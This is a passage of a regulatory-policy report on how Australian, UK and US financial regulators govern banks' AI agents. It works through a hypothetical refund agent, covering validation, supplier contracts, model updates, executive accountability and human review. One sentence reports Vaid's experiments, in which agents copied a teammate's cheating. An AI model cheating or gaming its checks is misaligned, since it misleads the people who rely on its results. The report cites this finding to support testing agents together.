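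Narayanan and Nagaraj propose an inventory that also controls which agents may run. Software scans each agent's configuration and queries the supplier's system for the model version in use. An agent that loses its validated status stops, and so does any agent that depends on its output. In a simulation with 17 agents, one agent's failure blocked the six that depended on its output and left the other ten working.

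That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers designed the rule to produce it. It also doesn't show that the system would recognise a bad decision. The system detects changes by comparing an agent's written reasoning with earlier examples (at least 500 for the riskiest agents), and reasoning can look normal when a decision is wrong. A simpler way of setting the threshold wrongly flagged about 90% of the riskiest agents that had not changed, a problem the researchers' preferred method avoided.

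If the refund agent relied on another agent to read receipts, automatically blocking the receipt reader after a failed check would also halt 4,000 refund decisions a day. The bank would then need its clerks again, possibly because of a false alarm. It might prefer to block only new versions that fail a test and have a person investigate other failures.

Hsu and colleagues focus on what a bank can justifiably claim about an agent. They propose a "reliability profile" describing how much the agent does alone, where it works, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls limit it. Each profile covers one deployed system, including its model version, tools and access rights, because a model that is harmless in one setting can be dangerous in another.

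A profile for the refund agent might state that it decides disputes over recorded card purchases without human approval, sends refunds only to the original card, pays no more than $500 per dispute and cannot open other customers' records. Any of these claims can prove false; for instance, if the agent's access rights let it pay another card, the claim about refunds is false even if the agent has never done so. The bank also cannot issue a profile if the agent has a serious safety failure, however good the agent's average performance is.

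The profile lists what would void it, such as a model update or a new tool, and when the bank needs to repeat only some of the tests. A bank can support its claim with its own records, with tests in its own environment or, most convincingly, with tests by an independent assessor. For platforms where staff create many agents, Hsu and colleagues suggest a separate profile for the platform. This profile sets a ceiling on what any agent built there can do, and one agent exceeding it would disprove the claim.

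This handles updates better than a certificate with a fixed one-year term, and an examiner could use it to compare banks. It is still a proposal, published as a working draft in September. It doesn't reduce the number of trials needed to support a claim about rare failures, and the profile doesn't cover whether an agent treats customers fairly.

### When every agent passes its own check

Fairness is difficult to validate because each part of a system can meet its own standard while the overall result is unacceptable. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) proves this with a simple lending example. Two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but one has shorter credit histories, so the lender's estimates for that group are less certain. Each agent subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from an applicant's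 score and approves anyone whose remaining score is high enough.

Suppose applicants with long histories and those with short ones both have estimated scores that average 60, with a standard deviation of 10, and the pass mark is 55. If the penalty is 2 points for long histories and 7 for short ones, the agent approves about 62% of the first group and 42% of the second. It would still pass a check that two people with the same final score receive the same decision.

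The example shows a little less than the paper's title suggests. A single agent would produce the same gap, so the problem is that the bank checks only consistency when it should also compare approval rates. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues call their result deliberately modest and acknowledge that the example mainly concerns shared signals and measurement quality. They do not claim to have shown discrimination at a real bank.

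Even checking each agent's approval rates would miss a disparity that builds up across a sequence of agents. Suppose the bank divides refund claims among three agents. The first checks that the claim is complete, the second screens it for fraud and the third decides. The bank requires each agent to pass newer customers at no less than 80% of the rate for established customers. If each agent's ratio is 90%, all three meet the standard. But a claim must pass all three, so newer customers receive refunds at only about 73% of the rate for established ones.

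The bank could find this by following claims from start to finish and comparing the final results for each group. In Vaid's experiments, agents that rarely cheated alone often copied a teammate's cheat, which is another reason to test all the agents together.

In SR 26-2, the agencies already advise banks to assess the aggregate risk from interactions between models and from shared data or assumptions. Because of the footnote, that advice covers a bank's credit-scoring models but not three agents that pass customers' claims to one another. The agencies could extend it to agents by revising the guidance, without new legislation.

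## Controlling the suppliers of AI models

A bank can retest its refund agent after each model update only if it knows about the update. The AI developer has that information, but financial regulators generally have no direct authority over developers. They instead require the bank to obtain the information and rights it needs by contract, and what it can obtain depends largely on its bargaining power.

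### From choosing a supplier to leaving it

CPS 230 allows a firm to rely on a service provider only if the firm can still meet all its prudential obligations. The firm must first decide which suppliers are material service providers, meaning those it relies on for a critical operation or that expose it to material operational risk. The refund agent cannot decide any case without its model, and refunds are very probably part of a critical operation, so the model's developer should qualify as a material service provider. Suppliers of core technology services are also on the standard's minimum list of material service providers. A bank that left the developer out would have to justify its decision, and APRA could overrule it.

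Before signing, the bank must run a suitable selection process and judge whether the developer can keep providing the service. It must also assess the risks of the developer's location and of relying on too few suppliers. Internal audit must review any plan to outsource a critical operation.

The contract must specify the service and the level of performance, cover data, audit access, liability, disputes and termination, and make the supplier responsible for its subcontractors' failures. It must also let APRA see documents and visit the supplier, and commit the supplier not to impede APRA's work. But the supplier makes these promises to the bank rather than to APRA. If it turned APRA's staff away, APRA's main recourse under the standard would be to make the bank change the arrangement.

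Once the service is running, the bank must regularly check the supplier's performance, the controls on the arrangement and whether both sides are keeping to the contract. It must also be able to leave the arrangement in an orderly way. It must tell APRA within 20 business days of signing or materially changing a contract for a critical operation, and send APRA a register of its material suppliers every year.

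The developer might not be the bank's direct supplier. The law firm HWL Ebsworth, in *Not so fast* (2026), points out that many businesses sell modified versions of a few developers' models. If the bank bought its refund agent from such a business, the developer would be a fourth party, meaning a supplier's supplier. The bank's contract would have to require the seller to disclose that it relied on the developer, but the bank might have no contract with the developer. APRA's guide to CPS 230 says that APRA expects a firm to take "reasonable steps" to list the fourth parties behind a critical operation. In its April letter on AI, APRA goes further and expects firms to map the full AI supply chain.

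Contracts that predated CPS 230 had to meet its requirements from their next renewal or 1 July 2026, whichever was earlier, according to APRA's *Operational risk management* (2026). Two months before that deadline, APRA reported that contracts often lagged behind firms' use of AI. It found limited evidence of specific terms on audit rights, model updates, incident notices or changes to data handling.

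CPS 230 requires a contract to address audit access and control of data, but it does not mention model updates. A bank could therefore argue that its contract complied even if the developer could change the model without telling the bank. APRA would have a good reply, because the contract must also enable the bank to meet its legal obligations, and the bank can hardly control an agent that changes without its knowledge. APRA could settle the point without amending the standard by adding a sentence to its guide stating that contracts must require notice of model changes.

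### The UK and US versions

UK banks have binding outsourcing rules, and the PRA's supervisory statement SS2/21 explains how it expects firms to follow them. Outsourcing means having a supplier do something the firm would otherwise do itself. The PRA expects equally robust controls for other supplier arrangements that carry similar risk, so a bank that runs its own agent on a rented model would avoid few controls by classing the model as a purchased tool rather than as outsourcing.

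In the US, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued joint guidance on third-party relationships in June 2023. The guidance covers each relationship from planning through due diligence, contract negotiation and monitoring to termination. It does not have the force of law, and the agencies have proposed to replace it.

| | Australia | United Kingdom | United States |
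|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of model updates | Not a specific contract term | Supplier must disclose developments that may materially affect its ability to do the work | Guidance suggests notice of significant changes |
| Audit | Contract must address audit access and let APRA see documents and visit | Contract must give the firm, its auditors and regulators access | Guidance suggests audit rights |
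| Subcontractors | Supplier must disclose those it materially relies on | Firm should be able to object to important changes | Guidance suggests notice or consent |
| Exit | Firm must be able to leave in an orderly way | Firm should keep and test an exit plan | Guidance suggests planning for termination |

The UK duty to disclose comes closest to covering a model update, but the supplier judges what is material. A developer that considers its new model an improvement may see nothing to disclose, even if the refund agent becomes worse at reading one kind of merchant evidence.

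UK firms also have some help in dividing responsibilities with AI suppliers. Breeden notes that a taskforce of industry and public authorities has published a "Shared Responsibility Model", an agreed baseline for how firms and suppliers manage security risks between them. A small bank can use it as a standard starting point, but it does not cover changes in how a model makes decisions.

### Learning of an update and refusing it

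None of these rules gives a bank the right to refuse an update, but some developers offer something close to it. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic let business customers choose either a dated version of a model, which stays the same after release, or a general name that switches to newer versions automatically. If the bank chose a dated version for its refund agent, a new model would not raise the agent's error rate from 1% to 4% overnight.

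Even when a bank uses a dated version of a model, the developer can still change the content filters and monitoring around it, and a filter that stops an agent halfway through a task can change the result. The bank therefore still needs its daily sample of decisions.

Developers also retire old versions. In 2025, Anthropic's published policy was to give at least 60 days' notice, or about 42 working days, before retiring a publicly released model. The bank could run 1,000 past disputes through the replacement within a day or so and learn whether ordinary errors had increased. Showing that the replacement leaks customers' details in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases is much harder, because it requires checking 30,000 replies. If people had to read them all, the work would occupy 16 full-time clerks for the whole notice period, leaving no time to correct any problems they found.

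A bank with enough bargaining power should probably ask its supplier for six months' notice before a model is retired and the right to test the replacement before the old version is withdrawn. These terms would also fit the expectation in APRA's April letter that firms be able to understand material changes to a model throughout the life of the service.

### Auditing the developer and recovering losses

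AI developers commonly give business customers independent auditors' reports on the developers' security controls. These reports help with due diligence under CPS 234, but they cover matters such as who can access customers' data and would not reveal that a new model had started misreading receipts.

Inspectors visiting the developer can check how it approves releases and handles incidents, but nobody can read through a foundation model and find the fault that affects one bank's refund policy. The bank would learn more about such a fault from its own tests. Its most useful audit rights would cover the developer's test results for each version, the model's known weaknesses and any incidents at other customers. The PRA accepts joint audits, so several banks could share the cost of one.

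Liability clauses give the bank limited protection. CPS 230 requires the contract to deal with liability but sets no minimum amount. In 2025, the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic generally capped each company's liability at about a year's fees and included no promise of accurate outputs. If the refund agent's model costs ten cents per dispute, a year's fees would be $146,000. Thirty days of extra wrong refunds would cost the bank $432,000, about three times the cap. The bank might recover nothing, because the developer never promised accuracy.

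### The bank's bargaining position

Large technology suppliers objected to CPS 230 when it was a draft. iTnews' *Australia's banks, insurers have three years to renegotiate cloud and IT contracts* reports that Amazon's cloud business and Salesforce were among those opposing parts of it, including the duty to assess where a supplier is located.

When APRA later consulted on exemptions from the contract requirements, some financial firms asked for them to cover information technology and cloud suppliers, because large international companies were hard to negotiate with. APRA refused. McCarthy Hockey writes in *Final targeted amendments to CPS 230 Operational Risk Management* that the exemptions are for types of supplier with which no firm can negotiate its own terms. She says that large firms tend to win better contracts first and that the improvements then spread to the rest of the industry.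 APRA can still exempt an individual arrangement, but it expects the scope of exemptions to narrow over time.

This was a sensible decision for AI because an exemption would have removed what little pressure the rules put on developers, who have an incentive to keep large banks as customers. But AI contracts had shown little of the improvement McCarthy Hockey describes by late 2025, when APRA found weak terms at some of the country's largest firms. HWL Ebsworth suggests that firms may have accepted substandard contracts because they adopted AI quickly and had little negotiating power.

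The US guidance gives a bank in this position more practical advice. The bank can accept the remaining risk if it is tolerable, look for another supplier, do the work itself or negotiate jointly with other banks. A small bank using the refund agent probably has the best chance of getting six months' notice through joint negotiation.

### Moving to another model

If the bank changes models, it has to repeat most of its validation. It can reuse its test cases, payment limits and access controls, but it needs new test results.

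The bank can do some of this work before it has to switch suppliers. Staff already decide 50 randomly chosen disputes a day to check the agent. The bank could send the same 50 to a second supplier's model, without letting it pay anyone, and compare its answers with the staff's decisions. After 20 days it would have results on 1,000 cases, for little more than the cost of running the model. The bank would then know roughly how the substitute performs on the current mix of claims, but not how often rare failures occur.

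Firms were given a reason to prepare for losing access to a model in 2026. On 12 June, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers after receiving a US export control directive (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). The directive told the company to suspend access for foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic cut off everyone to make sure it complied.

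The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* reports that allied governments, banks and companies lost access to Mythos overnight after spending months securing it. The US lifted the restrictions after about three weeks (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Fable then returned to public use, but Mythos came back at first only for certain US organisations, according to Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI but not Mythos*.

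Few critical services in Australia can have depended on Mythos, because organisations there had only just gained access. But if the refund agent had run on one of these models, and clerks had decided 1,000 cases a day in its place, a 20-day suspension would have left a backlog of 60,000 disputes. The agent would then have needed 15 days at twice its normal rate to clear it. A contractual notice period would not have helped, because the developer had to obey the government. However, the directive named only two models, so a bank that had also tested an older Anthropic model could have switched to it without changing supplier.

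In a speech later that month, APRA called dependence on advanced AI a "sovereign access risk", as well as a supplier and concentration risk. It told boards to ask who controls access to a model and what their firm would do if it lost that access.

CPS 230 covers this risk only in part. A bank must notify APRA before entering a material offshoring arrangement, but the standard defines offshoring by where the supplier performs the service. If an American developer ran the refund agent's model in a Sydney data centre, the bank would not have to notify APRA in advance. The June directive would still have cut off the bank's access, because it applied to foreign nationals wherever they were. The bank's duty to assess a supplier before signing is broad enough to include this risk, but the bank would have to identify the risk itself.

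### Dependence on a few suppliers

APRA's review of 11 large firms in late 2025 found that some depended heavily on one provider for several uses of AI. It also found that AI was increasingly built into other software, which could hide the underlying model, its training data and the fourth parties involved. Most firms had not shown they could replace a critical AI provider.

These weaknesses can combine. A bank might buy its refund agent from one company and, as its substitution plan, a backup from another, then discover in an outage that both run on the same developer's model. To prevent this, the bank has to know which model each product uses and which cloud the model runs on, and its contracts should require both sellers to tell it before the model or cloud changes.

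The registers help APRA see shared dependencies that individual firms cannot. Firms first had to submit them by October 2025, and *APRA monitors tech outage threats* (Insurance News) reports that APRA began using them to find where the whole system relies on the same suppliers. *APRA warns AI and technology dependencies are reshaping financial system risks* (Recamara, 2026) reported in November 2026 that 80 of the top 100 service providers were offshore. *APRA calls Microsoft outage a "near miss" for financial system* (Bolivar, 2026) reported that almost 50 of the top offshore suppliers were based in the US.

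These figures cover service providers of every kind, so they do not measure dependence on AI developers. They are still some evidence that a decision in Washington could affect far more than one bank's refunds. Recamara reports that APRA will include AI-driven disruption in its stress test for the first time in 2027. Under the programme in its *Response to submissions*, APRA can also supervise a firm more closely if the firm's register looks unusual.

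### The UK's critical third parties

The UK Treasury can place a supplier under direct oversight if a failure in, or disruption to, its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury considers how important the services are to firms' essential activities, and how many and what kinds of firms use them. It must also consult the regulators and let the supplier respond.

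A designated supplier then owes duties to the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA. It must manage risks to its important services, including risks from its own suppliers, and control changes to those services. It must test whether it can withstand severe disruption, report serious incidents to the regulators and affected firms, and plan for the end of a service. The regulators can demand information, commission expert reviews and give the supplier directions. As a last resort, they can stop it from providing services to UK financial firms.

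For several years these duties applied to nobody. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked why the Treasury had been so slow and called on it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. Breeden replied in April that officials were still gathering evidence, and confirmed that an AI provider could qualify for designation if a failure of its services would threaten financial stability.

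Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* that the first designations took effect on 13 July and covered Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. In November, the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three other suppliers, bringing the total to nine, according to Wraight (2026) in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*.

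The July designations largely meet the committee's request on cloud providers, but only partly meet it on AI. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop AI models, but Claims Journal's *UK to Regulate Cloud Service Providers Microsoft, Google And Others* (2026) describes the four designated companies as cloud service providers. The designations also apply only to particular legal entities. International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*, for example, names Google's cloud company for Europe, the Middle East and Africa rather than Google as a whole. If the refund agent's model came from an undesignated developer that rented computers from one of these companies, the regulators would directly oversee the computers but not the developer.

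Designation has clear advantages over contracts. A designated supplier cannot negotiate its way out of its duties, which protect a small bank's customers as much as a large bank's. Under a contract, a bank can learn only what the supplier has agreed to tell it. Regulators can question a designated supplier about risks that no single customer can see, such as how many banks would lose a service at once.

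But designation would do little about the refund agent's silent fault. The regime concerns threats to the whole financial system, and an update that costs one bank $14,400 a day is not one. The duty to control changes also does not let a bank veto them. Firms therefore remain responsible for their own due diligence and contingency plans, as International Adviser notes. The test for designation includes how much the financial system depends on a supplier, so the Treasury might have no grounds to designate a developer until many firms already rely on it.

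### What Australia and the US have in its place

US regulators have had some direct power over banks' suppliers since the Bank Service Company Act of 1962. When a supplier performs certain services for a bank, the federal banking agencies can examine that work as if the bank had done it on its own premises. They do not have to designate the supplier first or show that it matters to the whole financial system.

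The act covers clerical, bookkeeping, statistical and similar functions. Deciding card disputes sounds like clerical work, so a company that ran a bank's whole refund service would probably fall within it. A developer that supplied only the model could argue that the bank was doing the work itself with rented software. Because the act concerns services to banks, it does not give federal agencies a similar power over an insurer's claims agent.

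APRA has no equivalent of the UK's designation of critical third parties and relies on banks' contracts, its registers and cooperation. It said in its April letter that its plans for supervising AI would include "AI supplier engagement", and it has invited major service providers to its roundtables. A developer that wants Australian banks as customers has good reason to cooperate. If it did not, APRA could require every bank to treat it as a material service provider and to change or end its arrangement with the developer, which might hurt the banks more than the developer. APRA would need a new act of parliament to give the developer itself a binding order, as UK regulators can with a critical third party.

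## Who answers for an agent: senior managers, boards and human oversight

APRA cannot give an AI developer a binding order, but it can hold a bank's executives responsible for how they rely on that developer. Australia and the UK both require financial firms to put named people in charge of each part of the business. Those people remain responsible when an agent does the work, although it is less certain that they can control the agent.

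### Duties attached to named people

Australia's *Financial Accountability Regime Act 2023* covers banks, insurers and superannuation trustees. Each firm must allocate responsibility for every part of its operations to senior executives, known as accountable persons, and register them with the regulators. *APRA and ASIC scrap two FAR reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) puts their number at about 4,500. They must act with honesty, integrity, and due skill, care and diligence, and deal openly with the regulators. They must also take reasonable steps to prevent anything likely to harm the firm's prudential standing or put it in material breach of financial law. When two executives hold the same responsibility, each bears it in full, so neither could excuse a failure by saying that the other was supervising the refund agent.

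In November 2026, APRA and ASIC stopped requiring firms to report these executives' key functions or show their direct reports, but the executives' duties did not change.

Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, regulators approve the people in a firm's most senior roles, and a written statement sets out what each is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager responsible for the area where the breach occurred, but only if they show that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

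UK regulators can fine a senior manager, whereas in Australia the firm faces a civil penalty and an executive who breaches these duties may lose part of a bonus or be disqualified. According to Clayton Utz's *The Financial Accountability Regime is finally here*, Australia's Parliament debated civil liability for individuals at length but passed the bill without it.

The US has no equivalent regime for bank executives. Federal agencies can fine or ban an individual for breaking the law or for unsafe practices. In 2020, for example, the former chief executive of Wells Fargo agreed to a $17.5 million penalty and a lifetime ban over the bank's sales practices. But a US bank does not have to tell regulators in advance which executive answers for each part of its business, so after a failure regulators would first have to work out who was in charge of the refund agent.

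### Why an agent's autonomy does not break the chain

An agent cannot take an executive's place in law. Mills cites the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, as saying that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. The Australian duties attach to an executive's area of responsibility, not to individual decisions, so an executive would still be accountable for refunds if the bank replaced every dispute clerk with the refund agent.

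Several people might be responsible for an agent that belongs to a firm's cards business, runs on systems managed by the technology head, and depends on an outside supplier. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks it unlikely that a UK senior manager could escape responsibility by pointing to the colleagues in charge of IT and risk, and advises each manager to expect to answer for the AI used in their own area.

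The Australian act gives four examples of what reasonable steps include. They fit an agent fairly well.

| What the act includes | What it could mean for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Appropriate governance, control and risk management | Payment limits, tests of each model version and daily samples |
| Safeguards against inappropriate delegation | A written decision on which disputes the agent may settle alone |
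| Procedures for finding and fixing problems | An alarm on the error rate and a way to repay customers |
| Appropriate action on non-compliance | Someone with the authority to stop the agent, who uses it |

The duty is to take reasonable steps, not to guarantee the result. If the bank did everything in the table and a silent fault still cost it $432,000, the executive in charge of refunds might not have breached that duty, even though responsibility for refunds was clearly assigned.

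Automation also removes a layer of accountability below the executive. A clerk who approves bad claims can lose their job, and UK conduct rules apply personally to most bank staff, but neither dismissal nor conduct rules work on an agent.

### What TSB's managers accepted from a supplier

The closest precedent is a 2018 IT migration at the UK bank TSB, which did not involve AI. That April, TSB moved its customers from a computer system run by Lloyds, its former owner, to one built by SABIS, an IT business owned by Sabadell, TSB's new owner. The data moved successfully, but branch, telephone, online and mobile banking immediately had problems. These affected all 550 branches and a significant proportion of TSB's 5.2 million customers, and the bank did not return to normal until December.

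The FCA and PRA fined TSB £48.65 million after a 30% discount for settling, and the bank paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to the Bank of England. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2022) to TSB dates the breaches from as early as December 2015, more than two years before the failure. The immediate causes were faults in configuration, capacity and coding, and the supplier had done much of that work. TSB was still responsible for overseeing it, even though the supplier belonged to the same corporate group.

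The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) to Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, shows what regulators expected of the individual. SABIS relied on 85 other companies and considered four of them critical. On 4 April 2018, it asked those four to confirm their readiness. The next day, it wrote to Abarca that three had confirmed and that it felt "comfortable" about the remaining tests. All but one of the four confirmations had caveats about unfinished work, and SABIS did not pass them to TSB at the time.

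On 17 April, Abarca told the board in a single paragraph that SABIS was prepared and that its confirmation was reliable. The board papers did not include the letter. The PRA found that the assurances were partly statements of good intention, and that Abarca should have investigated them further. TSB had also failed to reassess SABIS formally after problems with services that went live early. Contracts that met the outsourcing rules were no defence, because the bank's actual oversight also had to meet them.

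The PRA set Abarca's fine at £116,600, about 15% of a year's income, and cut it to £81,620 because he settled. The settlement also meant that no tribunal tested the PRA's view of what was reasonable. The penalty came five years after the failure.

An executive would be in a similar position if they approved a new model for the refund agent because the developer had written that it expected no loss of accuracy. They would be relying on a prediction rather than on evidence, such as results from 1,000 of the bank's own disputes. The precedent is weaker for mistakes made by more junior staff. Macfarlanes, a law firm, points out that the findings concerned Abarca's own assurance to the board, and that it remained to be seen whether a senior manager would be liable for the failings of subordinates. An executive could more easily contest liability if their team chose too small a sample without telling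 them.

### What boards have to understand

Boards can also rely too heavily on suppliers. In its April letter, APRA reported that the boards of the large firms it examined were keen on AI's benefits, but many were still developing the technical knowledge to challenge management about AI's risks. It found that boards relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries without properly examining issues such as unpredictable model behaviour and the effect on critical operations. TSB's directors had likewise worked from a summary of a supplier's letter.

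APRA expects boards to understand AI well enough to set strategy and challenge management. It expects executives to assign an owner for each stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning. This matters for the refund agent because the team that builds it may move on, leaving nobody to notice that a change in refund policy has made the agent's instructions out of date.

A director does not need to know how a foundation model works to ask what share of refund decisions was wrong last month, who measured it and what happened when the supplier last changed the model. A supplier's presentation is unlikely to contain the answers, because only the bank can measure errors in its own cases.

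Directors should also ask who may switch the agent off and, as APRA and ASIC suggested in August, whether the firm has tested such decisions under pressure.

### When people only approve or watch

Mills finds that the Senior Managers Regime works well when people use AI as a tool, work alongside it, or receive its recommendations but decide for themselves. It becomes more complex to apply when the AI prepares an action and a person authorises it. He places the "pressure point" where the AI acts alone and a person monitors it. Accountability remains clear but is harder to exercise, because the firm may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control.

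This judgement is based on 140 written submissions and many meetings, not a study of cases that went wrong. Mills also says that less opaque models and better tools for checking them could ease the strain. But simple arithmetic supports his concern.

Clerks would need about 133 hours a day to approve all 4,000 refund decisions at two minutes each. Even if they caught all 40 of the agent's usual mistakes, and all 40 were overpayments, they would save the bank $4,800 a day. That covers the expense only if a clerk costs less than $36 an hour, so the bank will want to use fewer people.

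Suppose the firm keeps three clerks, who have 22.5 working hours a day between them. If they have to approve every decision, they get about 20 seconds for each. A clerk can read the agent's summary in that time but cannot compare it with the receipt, and will probably learn to click "approve". If the clerks instead spend ten minutes deciding each case themselves, they can check 135 a day, or about 3%. That sample would contain one or two of the 40 mistakes, and the rest would go uncorrected. The manager can use the sample to judge how well the agent is working, but most customers would still get a decision that no person has seen.

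APRA expects "human involvement for high-risk decisions" but does not define which decisions are high-risk. A single $120 refund hardly qualifies, but moving the agent to a new model version might, because it affects every later case. A person could spend a week reviewing that change. A bank would gain more from human judgement there, and on unusually large or disputed claims, than from a 20-second check of every case.

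### How well people check automated advice

Experiments suggest that people often fail to correct a machine even when they have time to do so. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either the model's ordinary advice or advice with errors planted in three of the cases. The doctors scored 85% on average with the ordinary advice and 73% with the planted errors, although they were free to ignore the advice.

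Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

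In both experiments the AI recommended and a person decided. Mills considers the regime effective at this stage, though he adds that managers may need to ensure people challenge the AI properly. The results suggest that this condition is harder to meet than it sounds, and that human control can weaken well before people become observers.

A better agent may make human review worse. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters assess 44 CVs with AI help. Recruiters with a higher-quality AI judged the candidates less accurately than those with a lower-quality one, because they put in less effort. Rare mistakes are also easier to miss. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for target objects in cluttered images, much as baggage screeners do. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained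 one, but 30% when only 1% did. The refund agent also gets about 1% of its cases wrong, though judging a claim is a different task from searching an image.

Human checking can also introduce mistakes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Where the AI alone outperformed people, adding a person tended to reduce performance.

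Suppose clerks catch 70% of the refund agent's mistakes but wrongly overrule 1% of its correct decisions. The table shows how many of the 4,000 decisions would be wrong each day.

| Agent's error rate | Wrong without clerks | Mistakes clerks miss | Correct decisions clerks overrule | Wrong with clerks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 12 | 40 | 52 |
| 4% | 160 | 48 | 38 | 86 |

On these assumptions, case-by-case approval makes the service slightly worse on a normal day and much better during a fault. This is a reason to check samples routinely and to introduce case-by-case approval when a sample suggests a fault.

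None of these experiments involved bank clerks or lasted for months, so they are a poor guide to the exact catch rate at any bank. A bank could measure its own rate by putting 50 disputes with known wrong decisions into the clerks' queue each week and counting how many they catch. If they catch 20, the manager knows that approval stops only about 40% of mistakes of that kind.

Changing the order of work can also help. In an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that making participants think before accepting an AI's advice, for instance by deciding first, reduced over-reliance more than explaining the advice did. Participants disliked the designs that helped most, but a bank should still have the clerks who check its daily sample decide each case before they see the agent's answer.

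### Is guidance on reasonable steps enough?

UK regulators have chosen to address AI through guidance. The FCA had earlier consulted on whether to create a specific senior manager responsibility for AI or explain what reasonable steps would involve, according to Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI*. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the regulators do not propose AI-specific rules, and that the FCA committed to describing good and poor practice instead. The FCA published a set of such examples, *AI in financial services* (2026), in October and updated it on 1 December.

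Firms largely wanted clarification. *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reported that in January legal experts were calling on the FCA to close gaps that could leave senior managers liable for AI failures. TheCityUK, an industry body, told the Mills Review that its members wanted targeted clarity on how the regime applies to particular uses of AI. Some favoured non-binding worked examples, while others wanted any clarification to address clearly evidenced problems. No firm told Mills that the accountability model itself should change. He recommends that the FCA clarify how managers can show they took reasonable steps, and thinks it can do so within the existing framework.

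There is a good case for this approach. The PRA penalised Abarca without a rule about computer migrations, and regulators can revise guidance as agents change. Guidance can also make the standard fairer. ASFA's *Lessons from UK enforcement cases* (2025), written for Australia's superannuation industry, notes that executives worry about a subjective test that regulators apply with hindsight. A specific responsibility for AI might even do harm if it led the head of cards to believe that someone else was responsible for the refund agent.

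The argument against relying on the existing standard is that what counts as "reasonable" depends partly on what other people do. The PRA concluded that Abarca's conduct fell outside "the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his position. If most banks checked 50 of their agents' decisions a quarter, an executive who did the same could argue that this was within the range, even though a fault might then cost $3.4 million before anyone noticed. General guidance would not stop standards from falling across the industry. To do that, guidance would have to set minimum requirements, such as testing each model version on the firm's own cases, measuring how many mistakes human checkers catch, and naming someone who can stop the agent.

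Even good guidance cannot give executives more control over a model than the technology allows. An executive who followed all of it might still be unable to explain why the model misread a receipt. For such errors, it makes more sense to limit what the agent may do and make the firm compensate customers than to search for an individual to blame.

On balance, specific guidance should be enough to make the existing duties work for agents like this one. If regulators later want to require firms to name an executive responsible for AI, they could probably do so without a new statute. The Australian act lets the minister prescribe further responsibilities by rule, and the UK regulators can add them to their own rulebooks. Fining Australian executives for failing to take reasonable steps, however, would require parliament to amend the act. APRA and ASIC said in September that the government planned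 to consult on reforms to that legislation.

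## What supervisors can see and enforce

Making an executive responsible for the refund agent achieves little if the regulator never learns that the agent has gone wrong. Regulators get much of their information about a bank from the bank itself. Once they learn of a failure, their powers to respond depend on whether the bank has broken a binding rule or only departed from guidance.

### How binding each rule is

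APRA makes its prudential standards under acts of parliament, so a bank that breaches CPS 230 or CPS 234 breaches a legal duty even if nobody has lost money. APRA's guides and letters create no such duty, but they show how APRA is likely to interpret the standards.

UK regulators also make binding rules, and they use supervisory statements to explain how firms should comply. Under their new rules on incident reporting, for example, a bank will have to report a serious incident as soon as practicable. The PRA's supervisory statement on those rules, *SS1/26* (2026), sets out an expectation that the bank will report within 24 hours of deciding that the incident is serious enough to report. A bank that took 30 hours because its whole technology team was restoring payments would miss the expectation but could still comply with the rule.

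US model risk guidance is the least binding. The OCC told banks in April that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A bank could disregard the guidance without consequence unless it also broke a law or operated unsafely, so extending SR 26-2 to AI agents would change less than critics of their exclusion suggest.

### When a bank must tell its regulator

Australian banks have notification duties under CPS 230 and CPS 234. UK banks have a general duty to tell the PRA anything it would reasonably expect to be told. The PRA's *PS7/26* (2026) and the FCA's *PS26/2* (2026) add specific reporting rules from 18 March 2027, and the general duty will continue.

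The new UK rules define an operational incident as an event, or a series of linked events, that disrupts a service to people outside the firm or affects the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of their data. A bank must report an incident to the PRA if it could threaten the bank's safety and soundness or, for systemically important banks, UK financial stability. The FCA's test for consumers is intolerable harm from which they cannot easily recover.

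Since 2022, US banks have had to tell their main federal regulator about serious computer-security incidents within 36 hours. A failed software upgrade can qualify, even if no attacker was involved.

The last column of the table applies each trigger to the silent fault, in which a model update raises the refund agent's error rate from 1% to 4%.

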